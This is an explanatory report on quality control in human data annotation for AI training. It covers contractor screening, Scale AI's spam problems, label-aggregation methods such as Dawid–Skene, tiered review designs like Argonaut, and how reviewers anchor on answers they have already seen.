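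Stricter checks also burden honest contractors. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Scale replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

### Testing, training and a trial

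A qualification test screens out people who cannot do the task or will not read its instructions. It can be a much better guide than a worker's reputation on a platform. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) asked 200 US workers on Mechanical Turk to judge summaries of documents. All had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent, but 62 missed a highlighted instruction in one passage to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 got everything right or nearly so.

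Good tests also check whether applicants can recognize an ambiguous question. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, used a test with ten questions about a passage of about 3,000 words, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, workers had to identify at least one of the ambiguous questions and answer at least seven of the other eight correctly. Of the 148 workers who took the test, 45 passed. Workers earned $5 for finishing and another $5 for passing, which gave them a reason to read the passage.

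An admission test stops working once applicants can get the answers without having the skills it tests. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants are competent, and the test passes 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others. The vendor admits 305 people, of whom 35 are unqualified. If the answers leak and half of the 700 unqualified applicants get them, the vendor admits about 638 people, most of them unqualified. The rise in the pass rate from 31 to 64 per cent would be a warning, but the people running admissions might mistake it for a sign of better recruiting.

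The answers can leak through the test itself. Naderi and Cutler invited back 26 workers with suspicious-looking ratings and had them compare pairs of videos with known answers. Fifteen passed at first but failed once the researchers re-encoded the worse video to make its file larger than the better one's. They had evidently been reading the file data instead of watching the videos. Vendors can also be careless with their documents. Scale kept instructions and training material for Google, Meta and xAI projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and sometimes edit, according to Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

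Training deals with honest mistakes by people who have the ability but don't yet know the project's rules. Vendors often seem to skimp on it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unpaid training time and inadequate training among US data workers' complaints. On Katya's second Mercor project, the induction call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. Paying for training gives recruits less reason to rush it, although some may take the fee and leave. Zhang and colleagues had workers summarise the instructions in their own words before the test. This was a sensible check in 2022, but a chatbot can now write the summary.

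The trial period is the first step in which the vendor assesses real work. Suppose a careful writer gets 10 per cent of items wrong and a careless one 50 per cent. The vendor has every trial item reviewed and keeps writers if the reviewer finds errors in no more than a fifth of their items. The table compares a perfect reviewer with the one in the running example, who catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 3 per cent of correct items.

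| Trial | Careful writers who pass | Careless writers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items, perfect reviewer | 93% | 5% |
| 10 items, typical reviewer | 95% | 34% |
| 20 items, perfect reviewer | 96% | 0.6% |
| 20 items, typical reviewer | 97% | 20% |

With an ordinary reviewer, a third of the careless writers pass the short trial because the reviewer misses so many of their mistakes. It would make sense to put the best reviewers on trial work, because missing an error there can mean admitting a writer who will make hundreds more.

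Trials also lose good workers. Of the 26 who passed the summary test, seven never started the ten longer tasks that came next, and another seven dropped out before finishing them. Zhang and colleagues paid a total of $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who remained. They needed at least eight tasks from a worker before they could tell that person's ratings from random noise. The 12 agreed well with one another but matched expert judgements less closely than the researchers had hoped.

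A contractor can beat a trial by working carefully until it ends, then speed up or sell the account while its record is good. A vendor that stops checking work when the trial ends has therefore mostly learned how people behave when they know someone is checking.

### Ten reviewers and 800 careless writers

Suppose a vendor skips these steps and admits 800 careless writers, who each submit three items an hour. Its ten reviewers can each check six items an hour, so together they review 60 of the 2,400 items submitted each hour, or 2.5 per cent.

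If half the items are wrong, the writers submit 1,200 errors an hour. Reviewers with a catch rate of 60 per cent fix 18 of them, while perfect reviewers would fix 30. Ignoring false corrections, the share of wrong items falls from 50 per cent to 49.25 per cent with the current reviewers and would fall to 48.75 per cent with perfect ones, so better reviewer training would barely reduce errors in the product. The vendor would need 400 reviewers, one for every two writers, to check everything.

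It could require every item to be reviewed before release. The queue would then grow by 2,340 items an hour, and after an eight-hour day it would take all ten reviewers another 312 hours to clear. With a deadline coming, somebody will probably either tell the reviewers to go faster, which lowers the catch rate, or release the queue unread. These figures are optimistic because they assume each writer submits three items an hour, which is an honest pace. People who paste in nonsense can submit twenty, and at that rate less than 0.4 per cent of items would be reviewed.

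The reviewers would do far better to judge writers instead of items. If the 800 are submitting obvious gibberish, one item is enough to expose each of them. At sixty checks an hour, each on a different writer, the reviewers would cover the group in a little over 13 hours. By then the writers would have submitted some 16,000 items, about 15,200 of them unopened, and the vendor would have to throw them all away. It can do that only if it holds back each writer's work until it has checked that writer. Subtler carelessness takes longer to expose, and at ten items per writer the same team would need more than three 40-hour weeks.

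Admission should therefore depend on how much reviewing the vendor can do, though a vendor that wins a large contract will be tempted to hire writers before reviewers. If the ten reviewers spend half their time on trials of 20 items, they can assess 60 recruits in a 40-hour week, and would need over 13 weeks for 800. Once trials are over, ten full-time reviewers could check 15 per cent of production work, the most Centific reviewed, for about 133 writers who each produce three items an hour.

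### The Bulba Experts programme

Scale AI ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI systems. Bulba was a code name for Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. The programme was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. In *Internal docs*, an investigation for the business magazine Inc., Blum concluded that unqualified people had flooded the programme with poor work. Blum drew on company documents from March 2023 to April 2024 and on former contractors.

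The documents called this work spam and described it as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes" (quoted in Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*). These three problems need different remedies. A reviewer can recognise gibberish in seconds, and a simple filter may catch it too. Finding incorrect information takes someone who knows the subject, and a reasoning passage written by ChatGPT may read better than an honest contractor's.

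The contractors came through Outlier and Remotasks, both Scale platforms. A former Remotasks queue manager, who reviewed and approved contractors' work, told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever". Customers required certain degrees for some projects, but nobody verified them. Another former contributor said, "They just hired everybody who could breathe." ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the same person said there had been "no authentication at the beginning".

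Review could not make up for this. The queue manager recalled that the team assigning contributors to projects once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team. The spammers went on to spam all of the team's tasks, the manager said, and there "weren't enough people to track them down". Former contractors said that many spammers got paid for nonsense because catching them all had become nearly impossible. Some who got caught came back through a VPN.

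Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A country ban removes honest contractors along with spammers, and the people most willing to fake a location are the most likely to return. It may also expand the market in accounts. Remotasks shut down its Kenyan business in March 2024, and all six taskers who answered AlgorithmWatch's advert for people to work on an Outlier account were from Kenya. Supervisors were also advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing, but such detectors are unreliable.

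Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery to customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because Inc.'s evidence concerns what contractors submitted and were paid for, while Scale's reply concerns what Google received. Nobody has published how many items Scale discarded, how much spam Google found in its deliveries or whether Google trained on it. The figure of 800 people is one manager's recollection, and some of them may have been honest but unqualified.

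If reviewers were as outnumbered as the manager described, they cannot have read most of the work before it left Scale. Scale would have had to rely on automatic filters or on discarding everything from suspect accounts. Those methods could remove a lot of gibberish but would be less likely to catch plausible wrong answers from contributors nobody suspected.

Scale AI has since described a much more thorough system in *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026). AI agents check each annotation against the project's rules, other programs look for machine-written text and suspicious behaviour, and contributors start on simpler projects before moving to harder ones. Because automatic checks cover every item, their value depends largely on the share of errors they catch. Scale reports that AI laboratories accept 97 per cent of its data on first delivery. That figure reflects what customers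 object to, and customers who check only a small sample will accept some errors.

### Banning honest contractors

A vendor that removes people in bulk will remove some who did nothing wrong. Among Scale's publicly accessible files, Business Insider found a spreadsheet naming nearly 1,000 contractors as "mistakenly banned". Ticong reports that other files, with titles such as "Good and Bad Folks" and "move all cheating taskers", listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels like "cheating". The list of mistaken bans suggests that somebody at Scale was checking past decisions, but the error rate can't be calculated without the total number of bans.

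Mistaken bans are hard to avoid when cheats are a small minority. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 contractors cheat, and a check flags 90 per cent of them along with 2 per cent of the honest ones. The vendor bans 450 cheats and 190 honest contractors. If only 1 per cent cheat, it bans 90 cheats and 198 honest contractors, so the same check does more harm than good. A reviewer with a high false-correction rate does similar harm to good writers' work, but a mistaken ban loses everything the writer would have produced.

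An appeal would correct some of these mistakes. The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* alleges that Outlier closed hundreds of accounts without warning, explanation or appeal, and kept the money their owners had earned. These claims come from the complainants, some of whom may have broken the rules. But a vendor that hears no appeals cannot find out which of them did, and it saves money whenever it withholds pay, even if the ban was wrong.

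### Expert pools at other vendors

Some customers have concluded that other vendors do better. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, citing TechCrunch, says that Meta found Scale's data below the promised standard and turned to Mercor and Surge, even after investing more than $14 billion in Scale. This is one customer's judgment, and no published comparison of the vendors' error rates supports it.

The newer expert vendors are not especially small, and they have had Scale's problems too. Mercor has recruited about 50,000 experts, according to Forbes, and around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Cox interviewed contractors about the dismissals for AI use on OpenAI projects, and two of them worked for Mercor. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor replied that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone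 it confirms has done it. We can't tell from these removals how many offenders it misses.

A list of highly qualified recruits is poor evidence of who wrote the items. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* also describes a year-long investigation by journalists at Africa Uncensored, who found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. A customer who wants experts therefore has to ask for the qualifications of each item's named writer, and for some proof that that person wrote it.

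The best evidence for careful selection comes from research projects. Naderi and Cutler ran their video test five times on Mechanical Turk, using workers they had already vetted, and five times on Prolific. The results were about equally consistent on both. Mechanical Turk supplied only about 21 suitable people per run, against 157 on Prolific, so a small, well-chosen group did roughly as well as a much larger one. A small pool also makes review easier. With 60 writers instead of 800, the ten reviewers could open a third of the work instead of 2.5 per cent.

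## Deciding what to review and how often

Ten reviewers can check a third of what 60 writers produce, so someone has to decide what to review. The vendor could instead pay several people to do each task separately, then combine their answers. This is a workable alternative to review for short judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful. For tasks that take hours, it usually costs too much, and the vendor has to choose which items get no review, one review or two.

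### Three people and a vote

Suppose three people each judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Under majority voting, the vendor accepts whichever answer at least two of them give. If they err independently, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. A majority of five would be right 83.7 per cent of the time. The vendor can skip the third person whenever the first two agree, since another vote could not change the result. That lowers the average number of people per reply from three to 2.4.

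One person and a reviewer might do better than either panel. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and spoils 3 per cent of correct answers, as in the running example, the pair gets 86 per cent right. But if the reviewer caught only 40 per cent of errors, the pair would get 80 per cent right, about the same as three voters.

Voting works only if people are right more often than they are wrong. If a confusing guideline misleads each of three voters 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right in only 35.2 per cent of cases, and adding more voters makes the result worse.

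A simple majority also gives a careless worker's vote the same weight as a careful one's. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a three-person example in which this goes badly wrong. Applied to harm ratings, it assumes that a fifth of the replies are truly harmful and that the three people have these habits:

| | Calls a harmful reply harmful | Calls a harmless reply harmful |
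|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 75% | 40% |
| Worker B | 65% | 30% |
| Worker C | 90% | 20% |

A and B call a reply harmful, and C calls it harmless. Out of 1,000 replies, 200 are harmful, and about 10 of those would get this combination of votes (200 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10). About 77 of the 800 harmless replies would get the same votes (800 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80). The majority's answer therefore has only an 11 per cent chance of being right.

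### Estimating error rates without an answer key

This calculation needs each worker's error rates. A vendor can measure them with gold items, but somebody has to prepare those. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the rates when nobody knows any of the right answers. Their example was patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things. The method alternates between two estimates:

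1. Estimate the answers, starting with a simple majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as provisionally correct and work out how often each worker gives each wrong label.
3. Estimate the answers again, this time using the workers' error rates as in the example above. The result for each item is a probability and not a verdict.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Toloka, a data-labelling platform, includes the method in its public software, and its documentation describes the same loop. Each worker has a table of error rates, with one entry for every combination of true label and given label, so you can tell a worker who calls everything harmful from one who guesses.

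The loop can overturn a majority. In a simplified case, three workers answer yes-or-no questions, with the two answers equally common. Two of the workers are right 60 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent, but the vendor doesn't know this. The majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time, less often than the third worker alone.

When the vendor compares each worker with the majority, the weak workers seem to be right 76 per cent of the time and the strong one 82 per cent. This overstates the weak workers' accuracy, because their own votes help to make up the majority. On these figures, when the two weak workers outvote the strong one, they have a 69 per cent chance of being right. The majority vote had treated those answers as certain. Once they count as doubtful, the estimates of accuracy become 70 per cent for the weak workers and 78 per cent for the strong one. After six rounds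 of Dawid and Skene's procedure, which they called "slow but sure", the strong worker's answer is more likely to be right than the other two's. Given enough items, the estimates eventually settle at the true 60 and 90 per cent, and the final answers are right 90 per cent of the time.

The method is reliable only if the workers err independently. If the two weak workers shared a misconception, they would agree unusually often, and the method would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. They add that the method cancels out a worker whose labels are unrelated to the truth, but cannot tell correct labels from incorrect ones if too many workers deliberately answer wrongly.

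Better statistical methods for combining labels can only partly make up for inaccurate annotators. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 fragments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as "method" or "finding". They collected 20 labels per fragment through each of two web interfaces. Majority voting matched a biomedical expert's labels for 48 per cent of fragments with one interface and 44 per cent with the other. Dawid and Skene's method matched about 55 per cent with both.

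The best of 48 combinations of interface, formula and clean-up rule got 81.5 per cent right, but a vendor without the expert's labels could not have known which to pick. That combination used a simpler version of the method, with a single error rate per worker, and excluded all labels from workers the researchers had dropped for poor work. With those labels included, the same version and interface got only 51.7 per cent right. The formula mattered about as much as the removals, since majority voting on the remaining labels got only 49 per cent right. With the other interface, removing poor workers raised the simpler version's result only from 66.3 to 67.1 per cent. A computer scientist on the team who knew the labelling scheme well got 85.9 per cent right alone.

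### Another opinion or a review?

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, tested voting and review on the same task. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Some gave only a rating, while others also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. In a third arrangement, reviewers saw one worker's rating and quotation and could agree or give a different rating.

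| Arrangement | People per page | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 65% |
| One judge who quotes a passage | 1 | 80% |
| One judge who quotes a passage, one reviewer | 2 | 85% |
| Five judges, majority vote | 5 | 84% |
| Five judges who quote passages, majority vote | 5 | 92% |
| One judge who quotes a passage, four reviewers | 5 | 96% |

One judge who had to supply a quotation, followed by a reviewer, did as well as five people voting without quotations. Experienced workers took about 26 seconds to review a rating, 29 seconds to make one with a quotation and 27 seconds to make one without, so the judge and reviewer together needed about 40 per cent as much working time as the five voters. Most of the improvement came from requiring a quotation, which by itself raised a single judge's accuracy by 15 percentage points. When the voters also had to quote, the advantage of review was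 much smaller. It disappeared when the researchers discarded judgements whose quotations resembled nobody else's, which raised the five voters' accuracy to 96 per cent, the same as that of the judge and reviewer.

Kutlu and colleagues also found that a single second-stage reviewer raised accuracy only from about 80 to 85 per cent. When judge and reviewer disagreed, the researchers counted the page as irrelevant, so the reviewer's decision was not always final. They report that the second-stage reviewer fixed 82 per cent of the first judge's errors and introduced none, but the table behind this claim leaves 96 per cent of pages correct, which is the result for four reviewers voting together.

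For short answers, the choice between voting and review matters less than whether people have to show their evidence. A quotation gives a reviewer something specific to check, whereas checking a label alone can take as long as doing the task again.

### Work too long to vote on

Two good answers to the loan question might agree on $1,080 but share hardly a sentence. A computer cannot count them as two votes for the same answer, and combining the best parts of each would itself be a writing task. Dawid and Skene's method cannot handle such answers either, because it needs a fixed list of labels to calculate how often a worker confuses one with another. Repetition also takes a lot of time. Three independent versions of a four-hour FINCH workflow would take twelve hours, and someone would still have to choose between them.

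People can vote on a judgement about long work instead of on the work itself. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), three trained experts compared pairs of research reports written by language models, using rubrics that covered eight aspects of a report's logic. The majority's preference became the label. This works for preference data, where only the label is needed, but it doesn't fix either report.

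Another approach is to split the work into steps small enough to combine. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, built an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. They found that roughly 30 per cent of the results of such open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, and one corrected a single spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, like the worker who replaced one adjective with a string of ten synonyms. The researchers' solution, Find-Fix-Verify, gives each step to different people. To shorten a paragraph:

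- In the Find step, ten workers each mark at least one passage that could be shorter. The software keeps those that at least a fifth of them agree on.
- In the Fix step, five workers rewrite each of those passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the text around the marked passage.
- In the Verify step, five new workers vote out rewrites that contain mistakes or change the meaning. Nobody can vote on their own rewrite.

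Separating Find from Fix prevents a lazy worker from choosing the easiest error and ignoring the rest. It also shows which rewrites are attempts at the same problem, so that people can vote on them. In a test, the proofreading version found 33 of 49 known errors and fixed 29 of those.

The final vote was a weaker check. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of these along with 15 sound ones, which lowered the ungrammatical share from 29 per cent to just under 20. Losing a sound rewrite does little harm when the passage has others, but a reviewer who made the same mistakes would do more harm in a pipeline with only one version of each item.

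Splitting the work also creates inconsistencies between the pieces. Workers who shortened different parts of one sentence sometimes made cuts that didn't fit together. In the loan item, one worker might correct the answer to $1,080 while another leaves the rubric giving credit for $1,296, so someone still has to read the whole item at the end.

### Argonaut's hierarchy

*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that keeps long tasks whole and reviews only some of them. Adam Marcus, a co-author, summed up the approach as "Review, don't repeat". Workers turned the price lists on small businesses' websites, mostly menus and lists of services, into structured data by correcting a program's first attempt. This usually took less than an hour but sometimes as many as three. Over almost three years, the system handled more than 1.3 million tasks and half a million hours of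 work.

The workforce was usually about 300 people, though it sometimes grew to nearly 1,000. Entry workers made up 78 per cent and produced the first version of each task. Reviewers, another 12 per cent, either edited and commented on that version or sent it back. The top reviewers, the remaining 10 per cent, could check anyone's work but mostly checked other reviewers'. A manager chosen from the best reviewers answered questions and looked for repeated misunderstandings in each worker's output. If several workers had the same problem, the manager might write a new training document. This is one of the few documented pipelines in which someone was responsible for noticing shared errors, although a manager promoted from within may share them.

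New entry workers studied a guide for several days and took a quiz. For the next four weeks, reviewers checked every task they completed. A trial this long estimates a worker's quality much better than the 10 or 20 items in the last section's example, but takes correspondingly more reviewing time. After the trial, reviewers checked less of a worker's output as it improved. The system ranked workers by speed and by how much reviewers changed in their poorer tasks, then promoted or demoted them accordingly.

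The company started with about 20 contractors and one employee, who reviewed all their work. The employee promoted the fast and accurate contractors to reviewer, and from then on reviewed only the reviewers. The new reviewers were therefore people whose work the employee had already read closely.

### Predicting which tasks contain errors

Argonaut had capacity for an average of 0.56 reviews per task. It allocated these reviews using TaskGrader, a statistical model that predicted what share of a task's lines a reviewer would change. The researchers trained and tested the model on about 60,000 tasks that reviewers had spot-checked over a year. Every few hours, the system used the scores of the last several thousand tasks to set a cut-off that would send the intended share to review.

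Targeted review helps because errors are concentrated in a minority of tasks. In 62 per cent of the tasks, reviewers changed less than 2.5 per cent of the lines, so reviewers who chose tasks at random would spend most of their time on work that needed almost no correction.

A model that chooses its own training data gradually becomes less reliable on the tasks it passes over. If it wrongly rates a certain kind of menu as safe, reviewers never open those menus and the model is never corrected. Haas and colleagues therefore set aside some reviews for tasks chosen at random. In their example, the budget allows for reviewing 30 per cent of tasks, of which the model selects 25 per cent and the other 5 per cent are selected at random. Only the random 5 per cent is used to train later versions of the model.

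The best predictors of error described the task, such as how long it took and how much the worker had changed. The worker's past record was less useful, probably in part because the system had already limited the hours of poor workers, which left fewer differences between workers to detect. A vendor that has let in hundreds of spammers will have larger differences between workers, so it should look at the worker first. General signals, including working time and time of day, predicted errors about as well as those specific to price lists, so a similar model might work for other kinds of tasks.

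Haas and colleagues used records of past reviews to calculate how much error different plans would have found. They compared random checks with the best mix of targeted first and second reviews. The third column below shows the error found as a percentage of what a single review of every task would find. On average, random checks of 20 per cent of tasks would find 20 per cent of that amount.

| Reviews per 100 tasks | Extra error found, compared with random checks | Error found (one review of every task = 100) | Share of reviewed tasks worth reviewing twice |
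|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 118% | 44 | 14.3% |
| 40 | 53.6% | 61 | 14.3% |
| 60 | 35.3% | 81 | 14.3% |
| 80 | 21.4% | 97 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 116 | 29.0% |

The 118 per cent figure applies only to the smallest review budget. The first 20 targeted reviews find 44 points of error, but each further 20 find only 16 to 20, about as many as random checks would. Nearly all of the advantage of targeting therefore comes from reviewing the worst tasks, so a vendor that can already review most of its work has much less to gain from a prediction model.

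With 100 reviews for 100 tasks, the best plan left more than 20 tasks unreviewed and gave others a second review, instead of reviewing every task once. The whole 16.2 per cent gain at that budget comes from this change. It works only if the second reviews are also targeted. A second review of a randomly chosen task found less than a first review of a new one, as expected from the tier formula.

### Changed lines and real errors

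In all of these figures, "error" means lines that a reviewer changed. Haas and colleagues found early on that this can be misleading. Workers could leave notes in a price list, such as that they couldn't find a menu, and the system counted an error whenever a reviewer reworded one. When the researchers excluded the notes, it seemed to them that the model's accuracy rose by nearly 5 per cent.

Two of the researchers compared tasks before and after a first review, without knowing which version was which, to see whether the reviewers' changes were improvements. Of 71 usable tasks, the reviewed version was better in 51 (71.8 per cent), no different in 13 (18.3 per cent) and worse in 7 (9.9 per cent). Both researchers judged 23 of the tasks; they agreed on 21, and one of them was undecided about the other two. In more than a quarter of the 71 tasks, the system had recorded "errors caught" although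 the reviewed version was no better or was worse.

The 9.9 per cent figure covers only tasks in which a reviewer changed more than 5 per cent of the lines, so it is not a false-correction rate. Many of those tasks were presumably wrong to begin with, and the sample left out every correct task that a reviewer left alone. It also left out small changes that did harm, such as one wrong digit in a price. With only seven cases, the true figure for heavily changed tasks could be anywhere from about 5 to 19 per cent.

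Counting changed lines works better for a long menu than for a rubric. The criterion that gives credit for $1,296 might be one line in thirty, so a model trained on changed lines would rank the loan item below one whose punctuation a reviewer had tidied throughout. A vendor that adopts this method should train its model on the seriousness of confirmed errors. Otherwise the model will learn to predict whatever reviewers tend to edit, including edits that enforce a mistaken rule.

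### What second reviewers changed

Haas and colleagues also looked at 39,180 tasks that had been reviewed twice. The share of a task that the first reviewer changed was almost unrelated to the share that the second changed (correlation 0.096, rank correlation 0.176). About 25 per cent of the fifth of tasks that first reviewers changed most were also in the fifth that second reviewers changed most, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

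Heavy changes in the first review are therefore a poor reason to order a second one. This helps the budget, because a second tier isn't just rechecking the same bad tasks. The researchers suggest that the second reviewers, who generally ranked higher, may have noticed harder errors, or that first reviewers' attention lapsed at different times.

Some of the second reviewers' changes may instead have been matters of taste, which would also be unrelated to what the first reviewer did. The figures show that second reviewers changed different things, but nobody judged blindly whether second reviews improved the tasks, so we can't tell whether they corrected different errors.

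### Rejections at each stage of HALO

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for every stage of a more recent pipeline. HALO is a benchmark for AI assistants that offer help before anyone asks. Like FINCH, it produces test material rather than training feedback, but each of its 400 scenarios is a long, free-form item much like those contractors write.

The stage names can be misleading, because people took part only in the "human audit". The writer was a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The "Validator" was an ordinary program that checked each scenario's format and ran its commands. The "Reviewer" was another language-model step that checked whether the scenario made sense, for instance whether it included a moment when help would come too early. The team revised whatever the human auditors sent back, so the audit was a review in this report's sense.

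| Stage | Who or what checked | Scenarios checked | Passed | Sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | Program | 568 | 509 | 59 (10.4%) |
| Reviewer | Language model | 509 | 400 | 109 (21.4%) |
| Human audit | Two people, plus a third if they disagreed | 400 | 289 | 111 (27.8%) |

The 568 candidates include revised versions of earlier ones, and the team no longer has the original files, so nobody can check the counts. The order of the stages still makes sense, because the check that takes the least work covers everything and people spend no time on scenarios that a program can reject. Calling in a third person only for disagreements kept the audit to 965 human verdicts, compared with 1,200 if three people had judged every scenario.

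After two automatic checks, people still objected to more than a quarter of the scenarios. These percentages are rejection rates, not catch rates. Nobody knows how many of the 109 scenarios the language model rejected were sound, or how many of the 289 that people passed were faulty.

The first two reviewers disagreed on 165 of the 400 scenarios. This agreement was no better than chance, since they would have disagreed on about 153 if each had approved scenarios at random at the overall rate of 74 per cent. Many of the objections may have been matters of opinion, or nearly every scenario may have had some flaw, with each reviewer noticing one about a quarter of the time. The third reviewer approved only 75 of the 165 disputed scenarios, which suggests that many of the objections had substance. Either way, a single human reviewer would have rejected a similar number of scenarios, but largely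 different ones.

### Splitting the review budget

The tier formula can also be applied to a single item. If the item has a chance p of being wrong, a review with catch rate c and false-correction rate f reduces the expected number of errors by

gain = pc − (1 − p)f

With the reviewer from the running example, 100 reviews of each kind would have these effects:

| Next review | Chance that the item is wrong | Net errors removed per 100 reviews |
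|---|---|---|
| First review of a suspicious item | 50% | 28.5 |
| Second review of the same item | 21.5% | 10.5 |
| First review of an average item | 20% | 9.6 |
| First review of a very safe item | 2% | −1.7 |

The rule is to rank all possible next reviews, whether first or second, by their gain per hour of reviewing time and work down the list until the hours run out. If some errors do more damage than others, the vendor should multiply the gain by the damage. Any item whose chance of being wrong is below the floor, 4.8 per cent here, is better left unreviewed unless the vendor needs the review for measurement.

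The second review in the table has a slightly larger gain than a first review of an average item. If the errors left after the first review are harder to find and the catch rate falls to 37.5 per cent, as in the earlier example of easy and hard errors, the second review's gain drops from 10.5 to 5.7, and the average item should be reviewed first.

A vendor with no measurements yet can start from Argonaut's proportions. With 1,000 long items and time for 200 reviews, after setting aside what new writers' trials need, it could divide them like this:

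- About 35 reviews go to items chosen at random. These keep the prediction model honest and can also serve as an audit sample.
- About 140 go to first reviews of the items most likely to contain a serious error. Until there is a model, unusually short working times and the writer's recent record are reasonable signals.
- About 25 go to second reviews of items that still look risky, whether or not the first reviewer changed much.

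Software should first check all 1,000 items for anything it can test, such as the interest calculation. Short answers with a fixed set of labels don't need this scheme. For those, the vendor can ask two people each for an answer and a quotation, and bring in a third when they disagree.

After a few weeks, the vendor can compare how many confirmed errors an hour of second reviews removes with how many an hour of first reviews removes on the least suspicious items selected for review. After subtracting the errors that reviewers introduced, it should move hours to whichever kind of review removes more. Random reviews will usually remove the fewest errors per hour, but the vendor should keep them because only they can reveal errors in items the model rates as safe.

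## Getting reviewers to find errors

Even when the right items go to review, reviewers may miss the errors, depending on how they work. Most reviewers start with the writer's finished answer in front of them, and people tend to accept such an answer. A vendor can counter this in several ways, but nearly all of them take extra reviewing time.

### Why reviewers accept a finished answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a figure or verdict they have already seen. A reviewer who starts from $1,296 as the interest on a $12,000 loan is likely to ask whether the figure looks reasonable, and it does. When the suggestion comes from a computer, researchers usually call this tendency automation bias.

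In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort breast X-rays into standard categories of cancer risk and showed them a category that an AI system had supposedly chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

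| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the radiologists as reviewers of pre-filled labels, the last column is their catch rate, and their false-correction rate is 18 to 20 per cent. At those rates, a batch of 40 labels with 12 errors would have about 15 errors after review by the inexperienced group and between 11 and 12 after review by the very experienced group. Some of this is ordinary disagreement about borderline images, and the comparison doesn't separate the harm done by wrong suggestions from the help given by right ones, but even the specialists missed more than half of the planted mistakes.

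In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave AI suggestions to some of 410 crowd workers labelling subjective material. The suggestions made the workers more confident and noticeably shifted the labels they chose, but didn't make them faster. AI models then appeared more accurate when the researchers scored them against those labels. In the same way, a vendor that measures its writers against reviewers who have seen the writers' answers will overestimate the writers' accuracy.

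Time limits make anchoring worse. A reviewer who handles six items an hour has ten minutes for each, which is enough for a loan calculation but far too little for a workflow that took four hours to write. Reviewers who are short of time check what they can see quickly, such as spelling, format and whether the answer matches the rubric.

Reviewers who know less than the writer have another reason to agree, because approving an answer is easier than confirming an error. Someone who half-suspects that a chemist's answer is wrong would have to learn some chemistry to be sure, and may lose an argument or some pay by objecting.

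Reviewers also trust the other tiers, with some reason. If writers get 95 per cent of items right, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 95 per cent of the time. Only measuring the errors reviewers find would distinguish that reviewer from one who reads carefully.

### What copied agreement is worth

An extra reviewer adds information only by judging independently. Wang used simulated AI agents to calculate how quickly copying removes this benefit. One agent proposes an answer and three others review it. Each is right 90 per cent of the time when judging alone, and on a tenth of tasks they all succeed or fail together.

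If none of the three reviewers copies the proposal, the majority decision is wrong 3.52 per cent of the time. If each reviewer can see the proposal and has an 80 per cent chance of repeating it, the majority is wrong 9.64 per cent of the time, which is barely better than the 10 per cent error rate of a single agent working alone.

With copying, all three reviewers approve a wrong proposal 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent without it. Unanimous agreement across all tasks also rises, from 69.1 to 91.2 per cent, so a manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that review had improved.

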